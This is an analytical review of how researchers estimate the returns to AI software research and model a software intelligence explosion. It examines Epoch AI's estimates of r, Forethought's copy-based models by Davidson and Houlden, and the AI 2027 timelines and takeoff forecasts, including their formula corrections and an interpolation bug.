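Stockfish is the only one of the five with a detailed history. Erdil and colleagues had 255 data points on its efficiency and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. They looked for the λ and β that made this history most likely, using a version of the research equation that allows for random variation and sudden jumps. One such jump came in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. The best fit was λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which gives an r of 0.83.

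The estimates of 0.83 and 2.4 differ because the first uses the cumulative stock of research and the second uses the yearly flow. Testing grew 23 percent a year, so the yearly flow, which is testing raised to the power 0.39, grew 9 percent. In steady growth, S^β would also grow 9 percent a year. But Stockfish's efficiency, S, grew 55 percent a year, so S^β grew about 26 percent. In the integrated form of the research equation, S^β tracks the accumulated stock of research, so the stock must have been growing nearly three times as fast as the flow, as happens in a young project with little research behind it. Dividing growth rates uses the flow, so it overstates r by the same factor.

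Davidson expected the opposite for AI, with the stock growing more slowly than the flow. Either can happen when growth isn't steady, and we need a long record of research input to tell which did.

For the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only software's average growth rate over the whole period. One number can't determine both λ and β, so they used a Bayesian method, which starts with a wide range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data. The 90 percent interval for r ran from 0.03 to 37.5 before they used any data, and the single data point for vision narrowed it to between 0.82 and 2.42.

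Some of this result comes from the starting assumptions rather than the single data point. Epoch chose assumptions under which software and research input would typically grow exponentially together, and in that case dividing their growth rates gives the right answer. The fitted 1.44 for vision is therefore only a weak check on the 1.45 from division. If vision's history resembled Stockfish's, the true r would be about 0.5, and an average growth rate couldn't reveal it.

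Epoch AI gives the most weight to Stockfish because its data are the best. They provide some evidence that testing affected progress, since a model in which it has no effect fits significantly worse (p = 0.004). But developers may have run more tests when they expected progress to be easy, which could bias r in either direction. Another drawback for takeoff models is that 0.83 is not a return to labour alone, because each test combines a developer's idea with the computer time needed to try it.

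### Choosing the research input

The parameter r is the input's doubling time divided by efficiency's doubling time, so two researchers who agree about efficiency can get very different values of r if they count different inputs.

For vision, Erdil and colleagues counted the people who wrote papers that the OpenAlex database tags with both "computer vision" and "deep learning". Deep learning was still a small field in 2012, so this count grew quickly, doubling about every 13 months. For reinforcement learning, they used a single, broader tag, and the number of authors doubled about every 18 months. Davidson's salary-weighted count of vision researchers grew only 20 percent a year, doubling every three and a half years.

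The first three rows below combine each of these growth rates with the same nine-month doubling time for vision. The second row is only an illustration, because its input comes from another field. The last three rows are for language models, with efficiency tripling every year, or doubling every 7.6 months.

| Efficiency | Research input | Input doubles every | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Authors on vision and deep learning | 13 months | 1.45 |
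| Vision | Authors on reinforcement learning | 18 months | 2.0 |
| Vision | Davidson's salary-weighted researchers | 42 months | 4.6 |
| Language models | OpenAI's staff | 10 months | 1.3 |
| Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute combined | 7 months | 0.96 |
| Language models | OpenAI's compute spending | 6 months | 0.85 |

The figures for OpenAI come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and cover the period after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. To combine staff and compute, they needed to know how much each contributes to research. They assumed that a company divides its budget so that another dollar would be equally useful on either, in which case each input's share of spending equals its weight. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which gives compute a weight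 of 59 percent. Counting only research staff, and including their equity and a broader set of research costs, raises this to about 75 percent. Ho and Whitfill used the average, 67 percent. With growth rates in natural logarithms, the calculation is

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

where 1.1 is the growth rate of software, 1.3 of compute spending and 0.85 of staff.

They also estimated r with the number of published papers as the input, using the Bayesian method from 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) lists their central estimate for language models as 1.89, with a 90 percent interval of 1.07 to 3.21. So with roughly the same efficiency rate, the two researchers got an r of nearly 2 by counting papers across the field and slightly less than 1 by looking at one laboratory. For vision, they kept the database tags from 2024 but counted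 papers instead of authors, and got a central estimate of 1.26 instead of 1.44.

Neither the whole field nor a single laboratory is clearly the right unit for measuring research inputs. Counting only papers on language models leaves out useful ideas from elsewhere, such as the transformer's residual connections, which owe a lot to computer vision research. Counting only OpenAI's staff and compute leaves out the academic research that OpenAI builds on. Ho and Whitfill think academic inputs have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise r. But academics can rarely test an idea at the scale of a leading model, so their ideas may be worth less to a laboratory.

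A takeoff model replaces a laboratory's own researchers with AI systems, which is a good reason to prefer the laboratory's figures. But a laboratory's software progress may depend partly on outside research that wouldn't speed up in the same way, and a single r for the laboratory doesn't show that dependence.

### Ten times a year instead of three

The efficiency rate is also uncertain. Writing for Epoch AI in 2026, Anson Ho argued that replacing the older rate of 3 times a year with his own guess of 10 should raise estimates of r "several-fold".

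If research input grew at the same rate, it would only about double the estimates of r, since the ratio of the logarithms is 2.1. To triple r, software would have to improve 27-fold a year. But a doubling would still raise the estimate for OpenAI's combined staff and compute from 0.96 to 2.0, well past the threshold for accelerating progress, and the estimate from published papers from 1.89 to about 4.

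In a footnote, Ho says he is unsure how fast software was improving before the recent rise of post-training, and thinks progress may have sped up. If so, dividing the new rate by the growth of research input over a decade or more would overstate r. Suppose software improved 3-fold a year for eight years and 10-fold a year for the next two. The average over the decade is 0.58 OOMs a year, or a factor of 3.8, which makes r only 22 percent higher than if software had improved 3-fold a year throughout.

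Using OpenAI's inputs since 2022 avoids much of this mismatch but creates another. Much of Ho's tenfold rate may come from better data. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and people outside their research teams do much of this work. A modeller who counts these gains in the numerator should also count the people and money that produced them. If that input has grown faster than OpenAI's staff and compute, r would be lower than 2.0.

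Ho came to think a software explosion was less likely, because some of the measured gains may come from larger training runs instead of research.

### When researchers and chips increase together

AI companies have hired researchers and bought chips at the same time. If both increase steadily, the data fit equally well with progress coming from researchers or from experiments, and more years of the same pattern don't help much. Erdil and colleagues had a similar problem with the US economy, where productivity and the number of researchers rose almost in step (a correlation of 0.974). For estimating λ and β separately, their 67 years of data held about as much information as three independent observations.

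The difference matters because in a software explosion the research labour multiplies while the chips stay the same. Epoch AI points out that software and hardware have historically improved at similar speeds, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas. In that case, some of the progress attributed to researchers in an estimate of r would not happen without new chips.

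Ho and Whitfill calculate the returns under an intermediate assumption, in which extra labour always helps but labour and compute keep their weights of one third and two thirds. With compute fixed, only labour's third of the return remains, so the estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other estimates are also below 1. If software actually improves tenfold a year, the estimate for language models rises to 1.3, but the one for OpenAI's combined inputs remains below 1, at 0.67.

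Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace compute instead of assuming it. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so they estimated the elasticity of substitution from how much companies increased their compute per employee in response. Their data consist of 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can make up for missing compute, and the usual test of whether r exceeds 1 applies. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of compute eventually limits progress however many researchers there are, and progress explodes only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find.

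They got both answers, depending on how they measured compute. The ordinary measure gave an elasticity of 2.58. They then allowed for the possibility that experiments have to grow with the largest models, and measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments a company has the compute to run. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

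The second result is weaker than the first. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier experiments each company could run never changed, even though that number is one of the two inputs they were trying to compare. They warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The first result uses the same rough ratio but depends on it less.

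Tadepalli leaves experiment compute out and considers only how AI labour replaces human labour. The efficiency rate is 2.5 times a year, which combines the estimate of 3.2 from Gundlach and colleagues for running costs with three estimates for training. Staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4 times a year. Dividing the growth rates gives an r of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. (An explosion in this model also requires AI to take over the remaining research tasks quickly enough.)

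In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true efficiency rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while learning how fast research input grew would remove only 11 percent. The second figure is probably too low, because the simulations cover a range of growth rates for laboratory staff but leave out uncertainty about whether staff is the right input. OpenAI's combined staff and compute grew at a rate at the top of that range, and using that rate would lower r to 0.8.

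Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) quote Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9 for r in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper whose authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and there were no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. They also say that a better estimate requires knowing how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Outsiders lack this data, and the paper suggests that governments consider making companies report it.

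Spending records would still show labour and compute rising together. Ho and Whitfill propose separating their effects with an experiment in which a company gives researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compares their progress. Testing whether the resulting ideas work at frontier scale would take as much compute as a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

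## Forethought's models of a software intelligence explosion

Epoch AI's estimates of r for computer vision and language models count doublings of training efficiency, but the feedback loop depends on getting more research from the same chips. Two papers from Forethought address this mismatch by changing the unit of S. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether software progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips once AI systems do all the research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, models how far and how fast that progress would go.

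### Software measured in copies

In both papers, software doubles when a developer can run twice as many copies of an AI system on the same compute, or gains an equally useful improvement. Davidson and Houlden count a capability gain as one doubling if it speeds up AI progress as much as doubling the number of copies would. Research labour is then proportional to S by definition. Measurement is hard because published efficiency rates aren't expressed in numbers of copies and must be converted.

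Their research equation is the usual one, with labour L and experiment compute C as inputs:

(1/S) dS/dt = a (L^α C^(1−α))^λ S^(−β), where L is proportional to S and C is constant

The weight of labour, α, is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, so p = λα = 0.3. Doubling the number of copies therefore multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.3, an increase of 23 percent. The return r becomes λα/β, and the threshold for acceleration is still 1.

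The value of p strongly affects how sharply progress accelerates. Eth and Davidson left the penalty for parallel work out of their illustrations, so at an r of 3 each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the one before. With p at 0.3, each doubling takes 87 percent as long as the one before.

A gain in thinking speed is fairly easy to convert into an equivalent gain in the number of copies. In Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the effect of automation, multiplying the number of copies by n is equivalent to multiplying thinking speed by n^0.6, because λ applies only to parallel work. A model that thinks 1.52 times faster (2^0.6) therefore counts as a doubling.

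Gains in capability are much harder to convert into software progress. Suppose researchers double training efficiency and a lab uses the gain to train a better model on the same compute. Davidson and Houlden count this as N + 0.5 doublings of software, where N is the number of times output per FLOP of runtime compute doubles when a model gets twice the effective training compute. The 0.5 comes from the square-root rule, under which doubling training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model of a given capability by a factor of √2. Toy machine-learning experiments suggest a total of about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden gave the experiments more weight and used 2.

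The extra 0.5 does not double count, because N already accounts for the additional compute needed to run a larger model. It would be 0 if the whole gain came from data and 1 if it all came from parameters. With N at 1.5, this uncertainty alone means the exchange rate could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5.

The exchange rate also depends on p, because a smarter researcher is worth more copies when extra copies are less useful. A gain in ability that makes progress 50% faster is worth about 2 copies if p is 0.6, 4 if p is 0.3 and 15 if p is 0.15. The simulations draw p from this range, 0.15 to 0.6, and draw r separately. Davidson and Houlden defend the separate draws by saying that their best evidence, from the growth rates of output and input, is about r itself. This defense works for efficiency, which people can measure without knowing p, but not for the part of r that comes from translating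 capability into copies, because that translation depends on p.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and make five adjustments.

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| × 2 | Better training also gives better capabilities | 2.8 |
| × 1.45 | Post-training enhancements | 4 |
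| × 0.75 | Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| × 9/16 | The scale of hardware stays fixed | 1.7 |
| − 0.5 | Software gets closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

The earlier paper made similar adjustments in rounder numbers. Eth and Davidson thought post-training and capability gains might each raise r by up to a factor of two, which gave a range of about 1 to 4. They then halved that range, to 0.5 to 2, to account for constant hardware.

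The factor of 1.45 for post-training gains is a fairly modest guess. If pretraining efficiency triples every year, the factor raises the total to about fivefold a year, while Anson Ho guesses tenfold. But r also depends on how fast the research input has grown. Adding post-training gains to the numerator doesn't distort r if the number of people working on post-training has grown as fast as the rest of the field. It has probably grown faster, since the specialty is newer, and that would make the factor smaller. Counting progress in copies can, in principle, account for techniques that use more runtime compute. A method that makes each AI researcher write 30 times as many tokens counts as progress only if it is worth more than the copies it displaces, but Davidson and Houlden don't show this subtraction.

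Some of the progress credited to researchers came from growing experiment compute, but Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter to allow for this. They argue that the most useful experiments are close in size to the largest training runs, which have grown along with experiment compute, so labs can't run many more of these experiments than before. Post-training research also depends less on large experiments.

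Davidson and Houlden's own equation suggests cutting r by more than a quarter. With equal weights on labour and compute, if both inputs had grown at the same rate, half of the measured return would disappear once compute stopped growing. A cut of one quarter is right only if the number of useful experiments has grown a third as fast as the number of researchers. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill gave labour a weight of one third and so kept only a third of their return. If Davidson and Houlden had halved r at this step, their final figure would have been 0.8 instead of 1.2.

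Eth and Davidson describe ways AI researchers might get around the shortage of compute. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, and OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI systems could also check experiments for bugs before running them and stop them as soon as the result was clear. These are good reasons to think researchers could learn more from a fixed amount of compute than they do now, but none of them quantifies the gain.

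**Hardware scale.** Each time labs got larger computers, researchers could look for algorithms that only work at the new scale, where nobody had yet found the easy ideas. On fixed hardware, this source of progress would run out. The effect is plausible, but Davidson and Houlden base the size of their reduction for it on a comparison that doesn't measure it. They divide Epoch AI's 9-month doubling time by the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found, reasoning that Hernandez and Brown held capability fixed.

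But Epoch AI's study held performance fixed too, so holding it fixed can't explain the gap. The two studies used different methods and periods, and 16 months is well inside Epoch AI's interval. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that a fixed capability isn't the same as a fixed hardware scale, since the hardware needed falls over time, and that progress on truly fixed hardware might be slightly faster. Without this cut, the final r would be 2.1.

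Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls linearly to zero as software approaches its physical limit. With about 10 orders of magnitude (OOMs) to go, an r of 1.7 loses 0.17 per OOM. They expect software to improve by 3 OOMs by 2030, which lowers r by about 0.5, to 1.2. But their simulations start with a median of 11 OOMs to go after those 3. Starting from 14 OOMs instead of 10 would make the final r about 1.3.

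The distance to the limits of software efficiency is mostly guesswork. Davidson and Houlden compare 10^28 FLOP to train the first AI that can automate research with about 10^24 FLOP for human learning. They widen this gap of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) to a range of 2 to 6. They then add 4 to 10 OOMs for learning more efficiently than people do, through factors such as better study material (3 to 300 times) and a fundamentally better learning algorithm (3 to 30 times). One reader asked why these factors couldn't be in the thousands or millions and said that the paper's formality was out of proportion to its evidence. Davidson agreed that the estimates of the limits were especially speculative and that a much wider range would be fair. When he raised the upper end by 6 OOMs, the chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year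 rose by about 10 percentage points.

The simulations draw the initial value of r from a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6, which is a third of the median of 1.2 to three times the median. This gives a 58 percent chance that r starts above 1. With a median of 0.8 and the same ninefold range, the chance would be 40 percent, so a single disputed step can determine whether acceleration is more likely than not.

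### Leaving capability out

As a check, Davidson and Houlden also estimate r from runtime savings alone, without translating capability. They again start from 1.4 and lower it to about 1, because the runtime saving may be as small as the square root of the training gain. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for separate savings such as quantization, better caching and sending easy tasks to smaller models. They call this broadly consistent with their main estimate of 1.2.

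The two figures aren't comparable because the main estimate includes the cuts for experiment compute, hardware scale and limits, which together remove 70 percent of r, and the runtime estimate includes none of them. If all three applied in full, the runtime estimate would be 0.3 to 0.6. The cut for hardware scale may be too large for gains such as quantization, but even without it the range would be only about 0.5 to 1.05. By Davidson and Houlden's reasoning, then, reducing the compute needed to run each copy would probably not sustain an explosion by itself. Most of the case for an explosion depends on how many copies a more capable model is worth.

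### Why software doubles every three months

To turn doublings into dates, Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently been doubling every 3 months. They start from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every 8 or 9 months. They shorten this to 6 months because the estimate leaves out post-training, then halve it to 3 because a doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to about two doublings in the number of copies.

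This does explain the number. The same factors appear in the estimate of r, and dividing 8.5 months by 1.45 and by 2 gives 2.9 months. Other figures in the paper give a similar result. The paper estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year and attributes half of that growth to software, so training efficiency improves √10 = 3.2-fold a year and doubles every 7.2 months. Dividing by both factors gives 2.5 months. If the tenfold rate already includes post-training, only the factor of 2 applies, which gives 3.6 months.

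The 3-month doubling time expresses a similar rate of progress in a different unit, so it is not evidence that software is improving faster than other researchers think. A modeller who used it as the doubling time of training efficiency would double the growth rate by mistake. The figure also depends on an uncertain exchange rate between the two units. It would be 3.5 months if each doubling of training efficiency produced 1.7 doublings of copies, and 2.4 months if it produced 2.5.

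The 6-month figure in this calculation is less certain than it looks. Eth and Davidson had already reached the same figure by taking the midpoint between 8 months for training and about 4 months for the cost of running a model. They point out that the 4-month figure includes savings that don't come from software, and that their 6-month figure leaves out some post-training gains. The later paper's 6-month figure is supposed to include those gains.

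Davidson and Houlden also adjust their parameters inconsistently. They multiply r by 9/16 because software would have improved more slowly on hardware of a fixed scale. If so, the doubling time on fixed hardware should also lengthen, from 3 months to 5.3, but they leave it at 3. Their cautious choice for the initial speed-up from automation may partly offset this omission.

### Turning doublings into years of progress

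That speed-up determines how fast the simulations start. Davidson and Houlden suppose that 30 AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed, replace every human researcher at an AI company. In their equation, the extra copies multiply the pace of software progress by 30^0.3 = 2.8 and the extra speed multiplies it by 30^0.5 = 5.5, for a total of 15. Surveys of AI researchers gave them figures from 10 to 28. They chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements. At the median, the first doubling takes 3/8 of a month, or 11 days.

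Results in copies would mean little to most readers, so Davidson and Houlden convert them into years of AI progress at recent rates:

- Software doubles every 3 months, so a year of software progress is 4 doublings.
- Software has supplied half of all progress, so a year of overall progress equals two years of software progress, or 8 doublings.

The simulations give about a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress at least three years of overall progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress at least ten years into one. For compression into four months, the chances are about 40 percent for three years of progress and 10 percent for ten.

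The one-year results depend little on whether progress accelerates. If r were 1 in every simulation and software never reached its limits, the pace would stay at its initial level. Fitting three years of progress into one year would then require an initial speed-up of at least 6, and fitting in ten years would require at least 20. Under the assumed range for the speed-up, the chances of these are 60 and 17 percent, almost exactly the published results, so the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down must roughly cancel out. The same calculation for four months gives a 21 percent chance of three years of progress and no chance of ten, so the four-month results do depend on acceleration.

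A low r would still limit progress. With the median speed-up of 8, an r of 1 gives four years of progress in the first year. An r of 0.7 gives slightly less than two years, even if r doesn't fall any further.

Six years of progress converts to 48 doublings, or about 280 trillion times as many copies. Davidson and Houlden illustrate the same six years with a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, in which a lab gets 1,000 times as many copies that think 4 times faster and are much more capable. The extra copies account for 10 of the 48 doublings and the speed for about 3. The other 35 come from greater capability, which the conversion expresses as additional copies even though nobody would run them.

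The paper's description of the ceiling on software progress is inconsistent with these conversions. Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling 6 to 16 years of progress away and say they convert years to doublings at 4 a year, so it is at most 64 doublings away. Ten years of progress takes 80 doublings, yet 18 percent of the simulations achieve that much within a year. The code therefore can't be using both conversions as the paper describes them. At 8 doublings a year, the ceiling would be 48 to 128 doublings away.

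Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which automation speeds up research gradually over five years. Because this version simulates the progress made before full automation, it starts with an r of 1.7 and three more orders of magnitude of room for improvement. The chance of ten years of progress happening in one year rises from 17 to 32 percent, while the chance of three years of progress happening in one year barely changes.

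### Time to retrain

Like Davidson's 2023 model, the basic model applies each software improvement immediately, with no delay for retraining. Davidson examines that delay in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025). He reasons that for AI progress to go twice as fast, research and training must both take half as long. If training efficiency doubles, a lab can halve the training time by training an equally capable model on half the compute.

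He estimates that software has to double about five times before the pace of research doubles. Retraining uses up one more doubling, so the pace of overall progress doubles after six, and acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. If the pace would otherwise double after one software doubling, retraining raises that to two, which makes the most extreme scenarios much less extreme.

The figure of five assumes an r of about 2.5. At the median r of 1.2, the pace doubles only after 20 software doublings, so one more makes little difference. Retraining should also mean giving up somewhat more progress when software is measured in copies. A twofold gain in training efficiency is worth 2 software doublings if the lab uses it to train a better model. If the lab uses it to save time instead, it keeps only the half-doubling from a model that needs less compute to run, so it gives up 1.5 doublings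 rather than 1.

Davidson and Houlden account for retraining by changing the rule for how long each doubling takes. In the basic model, each doubling takes 2^x times as long as the one before, with x = p(1/r − 1). The retraining version replaces x with x/(1 + |x|), which reduces both acceleration and slowdown. The results hardly change. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises slightly, from 17 to 19 percent, because labs whose progress is slowing have time for longer training runs.

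A second calculation in Davidson's note gives a much longer delay. He assumes that AI systems suddenly automate research when a training run still takes 100 days, and that the lab splits its compute equally between research and continual retraining. If software must double three times before its pace of improvement doubles, the time until the model's software level becomes infinite rises from 5 months to 16 months, or to 10 months if training runs initially take 30 days.

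The two answers differ because the 20 percent figure assumes that labs have already been shortening their training runs as progress sped up. That assumption would be reasonable if automation came gradually. In the main simulations it comes all at once, and software first doubles in 11 days, so the longer delay seems more relevant. Davidson concludes that an explosion would be unlikely to finish within 10 months if training still took about 3 months at the start, unless labs made large gains without retraining, for example through quantization or better scaffolding.

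### Objections to counting in copies

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, uses a different unit in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). It calls parallel workers "a much less natural unit than research taste quality". Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results, and the group expects it to drive most of any software explosion. The group also describes Davidson and Houlden's adjustments to r as ad hoc and says its own model already includes most of them.

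A reader of Davidson and Houlden's paper raised a related objection that, after a few months of an explosion, the best AI researchers might make discoveries that no number of copies of ordinary researchers could make in the same time. Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from smarter researchers, but replied that the model doesn't directly compare the best researchers with large numbers of ordinary ones. It works out how many extra researchers would speed up progress as much as a small step in ability, and assumes that every later step is worth the same. It also assumes that extra copies stay as useful as they are now, however many there are. He thinks both assumptions are unrealistic but hopes that they roughly cancel out.

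That is a good defence of copies as an accounting unit, but a modeller still has to estimate the size of the small step, and Davidson's own check suggests that his estimate may be too large. His median settings imply that ten times as much effective training compute makes research go 4 times faster. When he recalculated this from a survey of AI researchers and Greenblatt's estimates of how ability grows with compute, he got 2.2 times. Using this figure, with p at 0.3, would lower the exchange rate from 2 to about 1.1 and the final r from 1.2 to about 0.7. The discrepancy is probably smaller, because Greenblatt assumed that a lab would use some of the compute for more and faster copies. Measuring progress in research taste wouldn't avoid the problem, since a modeller would still have to estimate how much taste improves with effective compute.

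Other readers disliked combining so many things in a single number. One suspected that the estimate of r counted some gains twice and wanted separate measures of efficiency and quality. Another pointed out that the paper counts data as software, although much recent progress came from using text that already existed on the internet, which AI researchers can't discover again. Davidson called the neglect of data one of the model's biggest weaknesses.

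Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* responds to this objection by arguing that an explosion needs better data but not ever more of it, because software progress includes learning the same things from less data. Better data today comes largely from human experts and human-made software, so once AI systems surpass the experts, they will have to produce better training material than any that exists. The article predicts that this will slow an explosion without stopping it, since reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality. Such a slowdown would mean a lower r than the historical record suggests, and none of the five adjustments accounts for it.

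## The AI 2027 forecasts of April 2025

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and builds superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. Two forecasts published with it explain the dates. The timelines forecast covers the period until AI can do all of a leading company's coding, and the takeoff forecast continues from there to superintelligence. Both start from an amount of remaining work, measured in months or years, and divide it by how much AI speeds the work up, whereas Davidson and Epoch AI started from an efficiency doubling time.

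### Months at the 2024 rate

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a company will have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer and needs so little compute that the company can run 30 copies per engineer on 5 percent of its total. It measures how far away this is in months of AI progress at the 2024 rate. One version of the model extrapolates METR's time horizons. The other starts when AI matches the best humans on a set of research-engineering tasks, then adds up the gaps between that point and a superhuman coder. Lifland's median guesses for these gaps include 3 months for learning to handle large codebases and 6 months for learning to work without clear feedback.

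To convert these months into calendar time, Lifland and Jurkovic needed to know how much faster than in 2024 AI would be improving. They assumed that software had supplied half of AI progress in 2024 and compute the other half, and that AI assistance speeds up only the software half:

speed of AI progress = 0.5 × m + 0.5

The *progress multiplier*, m, measures how much AI speeds up software research. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines it by comparing a company that uses AI in its research with the same company working without any AI from after 2024. If m is 5, one week with AI produces as much algorithmic progress as five weeks without it. Overall progress is then 3 times as fast as in 2024, so a year of progress at the 2024 rate takes four months.

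A measured efficiency rate affects this forecast only through software's share of progress. In May 2025 Lifland raised that share from 50 to 55 percent, in line with his estimate that software improves 6.3 times a year. With m at 5, the higher share raises the speed of AI progress from 3 to 3.2 times the 2024 rate. The change moved his median dates only one to three months earlier.

### A lasting speed-up and a lasting growth rate

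The formula assumes that ideas never get harder to find, which means β is zero in the research equation. If AI made research twice as fast and stayed exactly that useful, software would therefore grow twice as fast forever. The AI Futures Project later admitted that it hadn't realised it was assuming this.

The multiplier compares research with and without AI at the same moment, and *Takeoff Forecast* states in a footnote that it excludes the effect of using up the easy ideas. That definition was sound, but applying the multiplier to the growth rate of 2024 was a mistake, because more of the easy ideas were still available then.

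For example, suppose research input and software have both been doubling every year, so r is 1. For simplicity, let λ and β also be 1, which makes S proportional to all the research so far. Now suppose AI suddenly doubles the research input. The table shows how many times a year software doubles afterwards.

| Years since the speed-up | April 2025 formula | Input stays at twice its rising trend | Input doubles once, then stays level |
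|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.14 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.07 | 0.39 |

The third column is the fairest comparison, because the forecast assumes that the human workforce keeps growing. Software growth jumps to two doublings a year, then falls back almost to one. After three years, S has risen 15-fold, compared with 8-fold without the speed-up and 64-fold under the April formula. In the long run, a permanent twofold speed-up makes S twice as high as it would have been without AI, which puts software one year ahead of its old trend. If input stays level after doubling, S rises only about fivefold in three years.

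Lifland explained the mistake with a more extreme case in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). An AI that made research a million times faster would transform progress if a company had it today, but it would achieve very little if algorithms were already close to their limits.

He had corrected the formula in May 2025, after feedback from a reader, Peter Johnson. Under the corrected formula, each doubling of total research effort yields the same amount of progress, as in Davidson's model. The correction moved the median date for a superhuman coder 13 months later in the time-horizon version and 8 months later in the other. Together with several smaller changes, it moved the time-horizon median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the other median from December 2028 to March 2030.

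Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that if no superhuman coder had arrived by about 2028, compute growth and human-driven software progress would each slow to half their earlier rates. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* called this implausible because both would still grow exponentially. Under the research equation, software can keep growing at half its old rate only if research input also keeps growing at half its old rate, which supports the critic on software unless companies keep expanding their research.

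### The interpolation bug

The forecast also needs values of m for the years before the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland and Jurkovic started at about 1.1 in 2025 and, at the superhuman coder, used medians of 8.5 (Lifland) and 5.5 (Jurkovic). They meant to have the part of m above 1 grow exponentially between these points, but their code did this with the whole of m. Halfway from 1.1 to 8.5, the two methods give

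intended: 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^0.5 = 1.87

actual: 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^0.5 = 3.06

In the simulation, overall AI progress at that point was therefore about twice as fast as in 2024, when it should have been 1.4 times as fast. When the forecasters disclosed the bug in December 2025, they estimated that it had shifted the median date by about nine months.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, had already described a symptom of this error. When titotal ran the formula backwards to 2022, it gave a multiplier of about 0.6, which implies that research sped up by at least 60 percent in three years. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 percent. The critique attributed the mismatch to an unjustified equation, but the intended formula would have passed this test,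 since its multiplier approaches 1 in the past and never drops below it. Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding other mistakes. About this part, they replied that they hadn't looked at it closely and that the overall effect of AI assistance seemed reasonable to them.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events have moved about 70 to 90 percent as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. That is a respectable result for such an aggressive scenario, but it hardly tests the software terms, because the scenario has AI speeding up software progress only 1.5-fold by early 2026. By the formula above, that makes overall progress 25 percent faster.

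### Years of human-only work

The takeoff forecast starts when a company has a superhuman coder and assumes the company's compute stays fixed. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how many years today's researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without help from AI. They then divided each estimate by the progress multiplier, which rises exponentially between milestones.

| Gap | Human-only years (median) | Progress multiplier | Calendar years (median) |
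|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4, with a 15% chance of none | 5 to 25 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 |

A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human researchers at every part of their job, again with 30 times the speed and numbers. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between a company's median researcher and its best. Getting from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one would take nine months if the multiplier stayed at 25 and less than one month if it stayed at 250. If the multiplier rose from 25 to 250 along the way, it would take about three and a half months.

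This calculation avoids the mistake in the timelines forecast. The human-only years already account for research getting harder, which is partly why they lengthen from 4 to 95. The multiplier then compares people and AI systems working on the same problems. Lifland made this point to AXRP, calling it "comparing like to like".

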